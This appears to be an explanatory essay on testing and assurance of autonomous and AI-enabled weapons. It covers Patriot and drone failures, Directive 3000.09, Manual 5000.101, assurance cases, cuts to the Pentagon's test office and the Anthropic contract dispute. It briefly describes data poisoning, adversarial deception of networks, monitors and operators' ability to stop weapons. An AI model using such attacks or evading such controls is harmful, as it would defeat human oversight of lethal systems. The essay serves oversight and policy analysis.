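The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats running software from Anduril, an American arms company, had failed in another Navy exercise that May. It also reported that a mechanical problem had damaged the engine of the company's YFQ-44A jet during a ground test. That damage is a setback for the aircraft's reliability but is not evidence about the software that flies it.

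Drones in Ukraine routinely use software that keeps them on course after jamming cuts their radio link. An operator has usually picked the target first. A 2025 CSIS report by Kateryna Bondar estimates that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The improvement is plausible because jamming defeats so many drones, but measuring reliability would also require a record of what the drones hit when they missed. Field results can also be poor. The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets.

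The harm from wrong classifications depends on how long the weapon can search. Scharre compares the HARM, a missile that an operator fires at a known or likely radar, with the Harpy, an Israeli drone that looks for radars over a wide area. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and the Harpy for more than two and a half hours. If objects they would mistake for targets turned up at the same steady rate, the Harpy would encounter more than 30 times as many. Most self-guiding drones in Ukraine are closer to the HARM, so their record provides little evidence about weapons that search for their own targets.

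### What accident records leave out

Failures that hurt nobody often leave no record. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) defines an accident as a failure that causes unintended harm to people, which excludes near misses. Before the invasion, Riggs's team was in a Patriot command post when an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, rushed in and shouted "Don't shoot!" at soldiers who were watching what appeared to be a missile. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy jet. A count of accidents by that definition would omit this event, although it revealed the fault weeks before anyone died.

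The record is incomplete even for well-studied accidents. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, and according to its public summary, there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Riggs reports that none of the data recorders in the battalion that shot down White were working. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* notes that Central Command had not disclosed how many Patriot missiles it fired.

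Small numbers also leave the failure rate very uncertain. If sorties were independent, two losses in 41,000 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 170,000. The share of engagements that went wrong depends on which incidents are counted. Hawley gets 2 out of 11, or 18 per cent. Ding includes the F-16, at which no Patriot fired, and gets 3 out of 12, or 25 per cent.

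In two cases, combat contradicted what people had concluded from tests. Shortly before the invasion, the general commanding the Patriot units told Riggs that many test shots had made him comfortable with the newest missile. Those shots were evidence that the missile could hit a target, but not that the target it was fired at in combat would be real. Three weeks after the airliner was destroyed, congressional auditors reported that crews in Aegis sea tests could work out the direction, timing and type of the simulated attacks. They had gathered their evidence before the accident, so hindsight did not shape it.

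A clean record can also mislead. After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, and Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at them. The Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft during the war because they didn't fire again.

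## Rules, assurance cases and audits

The Air Force restrained the Patriot crews only after three airmen had died. Other rules apply before a weapon enters service. For autonomous systems, the published US rules mostly list the questions a programme has to answer and let it set its own pass marks.

### Directive 3000.09

The American directive on autonomous weapons requires rigorous testing of hardware and software in realistic conditions. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) writes that its procedures are meant to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits, allow people to stop them, and resist enemy manipulation.

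On an armed patrol boat, some of these four aims would be much easier to check than others. A monitor can enforce the geographic limit. An operator can stop the boat only while the radio works. Checking whether the boat works as intended depends on how well someone has written down what it should do, and testers can check its resistance only to tricks they have thought of.

A weapon that selects its own targets must also pass two reviews by senior officials, though the directive exempts several groups of weapons. One group is operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. A new air-defence system that worked like the Patriot in automatic mode could therefore be exempt, although the Patriot's record is among the best reasons for having a review. Exempt weapons must still be tested.

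The deputy defence secretary can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", Breaking Defense reports. In 2019 a spokesperson told the outlet that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria for review, or officials had granted waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the department gave little information about later reviews despite months of questions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review has ever stopped or changed a weapon. A legislative provision reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would require the defence secretary to give notice of waivers, which would at least make it possible to count them.

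Learned software also makes it harder to decide when a weapon needs a new review. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* asked the Pentagon to define how the senior review would handle retrained models. The revised text calls for a new review when an approved weapon changes substantially, but someone still has to decide whether retraining a vision network qualifies. If every retraining did, a boat that received a new network each month would need twelve senior reviews a year, but if none did, the navy could sail with a network that officials never approved.

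The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. No replacement appears to have been published. If so, the 2023 version still applies. Gallego fears that a rushed rewrite will shorten testing. He also says an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians, so that the ally restricts American use of its bases. Accident rates from ordinary trials would not show whether a weapon could be manipulated in this way.

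According to Small Wars Journal, the memorandum also requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Testers can do little with these terms until each has a measure and a set of operating conditions.

### Manual 5000.101

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) supplies some. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational testing, in which an independent agency tries a system in conditions close to real use, as well as tests of whether the system survives attack. It divides the data for a learned component into four sets:

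- Developers train the network on the training set. Nobody may use this set to judge operational performance.
- Developers use the validation set, drawn from the same population, to check how well the network is learning and to adjust settings.
- Developers and testers share the test set, which measures the finished network.
- Testers keep the independent test set from the developers. It has no example in common with the other three sets, represents real operations, and includes unfamiliar examples and faulty inputs.

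Keeping the last set secret prevents the common mistake of treating a lucky score as evidence of a better network. Suppose the patrol boat's developers train 20 versions of the vision network, each of which is right about 90 per cent of vessels. They test all 20 on the same 400 images and keep the version with the best score. Chance alone moves each score by about 1.5 percentage points. If the versions made unrelated mistakes, the best of the 20 would score about 93 per cent, although it is no better than the others. Its expected score on images the developers had never used would still be 90 per cent. Real networks share many mistakes, so the effect would be smaller.

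The independent test set becomes less secret as testers use it. If they report its score after every update, the developers can start choosing versions by that score as well. The manual suggests adding images to the set over time, which helps if important decisions are based on the new images instead of the old ones.

Its ban on examples common to training and testing also allows near-duplicates. Two video frames of the same trawler, taken half a second apart, are different examples but nearly identical images, so a developer could train the network on one and a tester could test it on the other without breaking the rule. A stricter rule would put every image of a given vessel, or from a given voyage, into the same set.

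The manual also requires contracts and programme managers to give testers of learned software access to training data and trained models. Testers have to consider that training twice on the same data can produce different networks, and that compressing a network to fit the boat's computer can change how it performs. Survivability tests must include attempts to poison the training data, deceive the network, and extract information from it. Testers also have to evaluate whether users can predict what the machine will do when it leaves the conditions it was built for.

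For adaptability, the manual requires a plan for monitoring the system after fielding and criteria that trigger new tests. Testers must make it possible to detect drift in the data promptly and to return to an earlier version of the software or a safer mode. These duties are sensible, but detecting drift is the same problem that the experiments on unfamiliar inputs only partly solved. The manual suggests measuring how different the test data are from the training data, and how well the combinations of features in the data match those in the operating environment, but it sets no minimum for either.

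The manual's largest gap is that it "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, because procedures for testing such networks are the most mature. The agents that fought in the X-62A were trained by reinforcement learning, so the manual doesn't cover how to judge an aircraft that relied on them. Such an aircraft would still have to be tested under the general rules on operational testing, but testers would have no settled method.

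The manual is probably still in force. A later Department of Defense instruction relies on the manual's parent, Instruction 5000.98, and on two related manuals. In June 2026, the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, still listed the parent instruction without a replacement.

### Ethical principles without tests

The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI are that systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Manual 5000.101 requires each test strategy to document and demonstrate alignment with them. But the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook for testing autonomous systems acknowledges that the principles lack clear testing standards, so a programme has to demonstrate that its system is reliable, for example, without a clear standard to test it against.

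Besides poorly written requirements, the guidebook's summary lists the problem of opaque components, whose performance in untested scenarios is unknown. It also describes the Pentagon's measures of how people and autonomous machines work together as neither comprehensive nor mature. These admissions are good evidence about what can be checked, because the department had no obvious reason to understate its abilities. The guidebook is advice to test teams during development, not a directive, so they can ignore it without breaking a rule.

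### An assurance case for the patrol boat

One method the guidebook recommends is the assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues propose building Pentagon AI programmes around such cases in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). Several of them work in the Pentagon's AI office, but their paper is a proposal, not policy. Every case in their framework has the same top-level claim, that within a stated scope the system will do its job at an acceptable level of risk for its whole life.

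For the patrol boat, the scope might be 48-hour patrols in home waters, unarmed, with an operator ashore. The navy could divide the top-level claim into four sub-claims. The last column of the hypothetical case below gives an assessor's judgement of how likely each sub-claim is to be true, which is different from the confidence level of a statistical test.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Judged probability |
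|---|---|---|
| The boat stays inside its boundary | Proof of the monitor, braking trials, checks of position error | 99% |
| It completes at least 99 per cent of patrols without breaking down | 299 patrols without a failure | 95% |
| It decides at least 80 per cent of cases itself and gets at most 3 per cent of those wrong | Of 1,000 vessels met at sea, it decided 850 and got 14 wrong | 95% |
| It treats unfamiliar vessels as unknown, keeps its distance and calls | Successful tests with 12 kinds of unfamiliar vessel | 60% |

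All four have to be true for the top-level claim to hold. The probability that they are can't be higher than the lowest figure, 60 per cent. In the worst case the doubts never overlap and add up to 1 + 5 + 5 + 40 = 51 per cent, which leaves 49 per cent. So the assessor's confidence in the whole case lies between 49 and 60 per cent.

The navy has the most doubt about how the boat responds to unfamiliar vessels. Even if it removed every doubt about the other three sub-claims, its overall confidence would reach only 60 per cent. Halving the doubt about unfamiliar vessels would instead raise it to between 69 and 80 per cent. The assurance case therefore shows where more work is worth funding, which is hard to see from separate test reports.

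Besides improving the detectors, the navy could strengthen that link by narrowing the scope to waters where it knows nearly all the traffic, or by requiring the boat to keep 500 metres from every vessel, familiar or not. Either change would make the boat less useful but give the navy better grounds for relying on it.

The four sub-claims may also not be enough. The table omits the danger that a stopped boat poses to others, as in the drone boats' collision off California. An assurance case needs an argument that its list of hazards is complete, which evidence for the listed sub-claims cannot provide.

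Kapusta and colleagues give an example of how separate reviews can miss a hazard. Security testers look for familiar weaknesses in a robot's software, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. Neither examines whether a pattern stuck on an object, or a false sensor signal, could make the robot swerve, so the robot passes both reviews. Putting all the evidence into one argument makes such a gap easier to notice, provided someone asks which sub-claim covers it.

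Kapusta and colleagues also make every approval depend on continued checks, because a system's software and surroundings change. If the navy replaces the vision network, the third and fourth rows of the table lose much of their support, while the first keeps nearly all of it. The framework lets the developer choose the risk-assessment method. This makes the framework easy to combine with existing standards, but two programmes could both follow it and accept very different risks.

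### Confirmation bias

Kapusta and colleagues define an assurance case as an argument "demonstrating that an assurance claim ... is true", which presupposes that the claim is true. The engineer Nancy Leveson criticised such cases on these grounds in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She wanted them to look for ways it could be unsafe instead.

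The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had not identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, and treated the case as paperwork to confirm this.

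Defenders of assurance cases reply that developers should write the doubts into the argument. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want developers to search for "defeaters" (reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence might not support it) and record how they dealt with each. For the patrol boat, a second team could try to find a warship that the detector classifies as a merchant ship. The assurance case would include every example the team found.

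Abandoning assurance cases would not remove the bias either. Patriot users trusted the software despite the Army's own test results. An assurance case would have set out the claim that the software could be trusted alongside those results, and anyone who still explained them away would have had to do so in writing.

The reply is persuasive about what a good case should contain, but there is little experimental evidence on whether teams that record defeaters find more faults. A developer who is paid on delivery has a reason to stop looking for defeaters early, so the method needs a reviewer with the skill to find more and the authority to refuse approval.

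### British, European and civil aviation rules

The UK Ministry of Defence issued its rules for dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. They cover AI throughout the armed forces, including autonomous machines, and put into practice five ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022, including reliability. The main parts of the ministry have to name senior officers responsible for AI. British defence projects already had to produce safety cases for their equipment, so learned software comes under an existing system based on written arguments. As in the American manual, each project has to work out its own limits for errors and failures.

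Researchers at the University of York have developed a method for the part of the argument that concerns a learned component. Their guidance, known as AMLAS (2021), has six stages:

1. Define what the component does and what the wider system needs from it.
2. Turn those needs into safety requirements for the component.
3. Collect suitable data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it with data that its developers haven't used.
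6. Check it again after installing it in the full system.

Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. For the patrol boat, engineers would use the second stage to turn "keep clear of warships" into requirements such as the range at which the network must recognise a warship and how many images in a row it may get wrong. In the third, they would check whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They would then discover that a training set had 10,000 trawlers and 50 warships before anyone trained a network on it. A companion method, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system and its surroundings. Both methods are guides to arguing for safety, but following them does not guarantee that the argument is true.

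The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used solely for military purposes. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, a 2025 white paper from a working group under the European Defence Agency, brings together existing standards, ethical questions and verification methods. It has no legal force and does not certify systems, but it can help governments agree on terms, which matters if several of them buy the same boat.

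Civil aviation has the strictest tradition of certifying software, and learned components don't fit it. Under the current standard, engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement. They can do this for a line that limits the rudder angle, but a neural network may have two million learned numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular requirement. SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe have worked since 2019 on a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025. The first edition concentrates on models trained with supervised learning and frozen before use.

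AMLAS and the Pentagon's manual have much the same focus, so American military testers, British academics and the aviation industry have all started with frozen networks trained on labelled examples. This is good evidence that engineers know how to build an argument about such a network, but it also means that a navy with a boat that learns at sea would find little accepted guidance.

### Cuts to the independent test office

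Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 after scandals over weapons that had failed or been poorly tested. The office oversees operational tests and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. Under Manual 5000.101, programmes it oversees need its approval to depart from the manual.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), it had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and kept 30. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Warren's office (2026) puts the budget cut at almost 80 per cent.

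The office also oversees fewer programmes, though accounts of the numbers differ. According to the letter, the number fell from 265 to 173. Breaking Defense reports that the list held 173 programmes in May 2025 and that the office then removed 90. The letter's account fits better, because removing 90 programmes from 265 leaves 175, which is close to 173. On the letter's figures, the office went from about two programmes per civilian post to nearly six.

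Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), audited the effects in the first half of 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Each officer who assesses weapons had more programmes to cover, sometimes in unfamiliar fields. Breaking Defense reports a shortage of expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. The end of a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and officers had less of the secure space needed for classified work.

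Those officers told the auditors that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The officers were well informed, but they may also have wanted staffing restored. The audit did not measure whether faulty weapons had become more common, which would be difficult because the concern is about faults that nobody records. Its findings on the fall in staff and the lost access to data are firmer.

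Programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition receive especially little scrutiny. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that Congress had given the office 10.6 million dollars to oversee more of them. In February 2026, its oversight list included 15 of about 110 such programmes. Officers told GAO they were concerned that the armed services could use this route to avoid some operational tests.

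Outsiders now also see less of DOT&E's findings. Its annual reports had described faults in major weapons for decades, and the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in March. By 31 July, according to the letter from Warren's office, all the unclassified reports had gone from DOT&E's website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that readers now need a Defense Department access card. An official said the reports were restricted because foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble them into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

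The concern is reasonable, because many harmless facts can together reveal something useful, and AI makes them easy to assemble. But it is a better reason to edit future reports than to withdraw old ones that anyone could have copied. POGO, a group that monitors the government, found that the files were still on the department's site on 17 August, although the links to them were gone. It published copies. The letter also cites the federal law that requires an unclassified version of each report. On questions such as whether an autonomous boat can recognise the limits of its own judgement, these reports were among the few sources that came from neither the manufacturer nor the service buying the boat.

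### The case for speed

Hegseth argued that the office did redundant work that the law didn't require, and that this slowed the delivery of good weapons. He estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year. Warren's office has asked for the analysis behind that figure and for any study that justified the cuts.

A count of test posts doesn't measure the value of fielding systems quickly. While a navy waits for an autonomous boat, crews keep doing the dangerous job. If software changes monthly, a year-long test may produce good evidence about a version no longer in use. Kapusta and colleagues aim to make assurance rigorous, but they also want the Pentagon to field AI faster than it has in the past. They blame much of the delay on uncertainty about what testing requires.

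All of this supports clearer requirements and faster testing more strongly than it supports having fewer testers, since a smaller staff with more programmes will probably take longer over each one or examine it less closely. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former defence officials similarly accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding but warned about the loss of independent oversight.

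GAO had recommended a better way to save time in a December 2025 audit. It said the Pentagon should involve testers in planning a programme, test in repeated short rounds, use digital models and collect users' views throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had addressed none of them, according to Warren's office. Early involvement would be particularly useful for autonomous systems, because a tester who sees "the system shall know its limits" in a draft contract can ask for a measurable requirement before anyone builds the system.

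### Proposals in the Senate

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the bill would require that operators can supervise autonomous weapons, intervene and take manual control, and that systems keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets. The independent test office would have to ensure that the systems work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", although the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

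Some of these requirements are easier to meet than others. A boat can record its camera images, confidence scores and software version, and such data would have helped investigators of the Patriot accidents. A learned network has no readable logic to record, so explaining its choice would require a separate analysis that may be wrong. Manual control fails when an enemy jams the radio, so testers would need to know what the boat must do then.

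The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This may be the draft's most useful provision for reliability. The repository would include events that accident counts leave out, such as the Patriot crew's near miss before the 2003 invasion. Analysts could calculate failure rates from it only if it also recorded hours of use.

No comparable international requirement exists yet, although governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva for years.

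### Anthropic's refusal

A contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 was partly about reliability. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association calls the Pentagon's response, which included naming Anthropic a supply-chain risk, coercive and unprecedented.

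Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to run such weapons, though he did not reject the weapons in principle. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents built on language models had gained much more in accuracy than in reliability, which fits his view, although they tested the agents on digital tasks. The Pentagon held that the law and its own commanders should determine how it uses what it buys.

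A developer knows how its model fails in tests, but may not know what weapon the model would control, which limits a monitor would enforce, or what targets it would face. The military knows those things but has less experience with the model. Judging whether the model is reliable enough requires both kinds of knowledge, because a model that chooses among search patterns for an unarmed boat needs to be far less reliable than one that selects targets. Neither a company's general refusal nor a general right to use the model for any lawful purpose specifies the task or the acceptable failure rate.

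Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, reports that the June memorandum bars vendors from disabling models the military has deployed. This protects one kind of reliability, because a vendor could otherwise switch off a boat's software during a patrol. But a vendor that discovers a dangerous fault may need to withdraw a model quickly, and according to Small Wars Journal's summary, the memorandum requires federal approval to do so.

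An agreed test might have narrowed the disagreement, but the Pentagon's Manual 5000.101 offered none for Claude, because it excludes generative AI until procedures for testing it mature.
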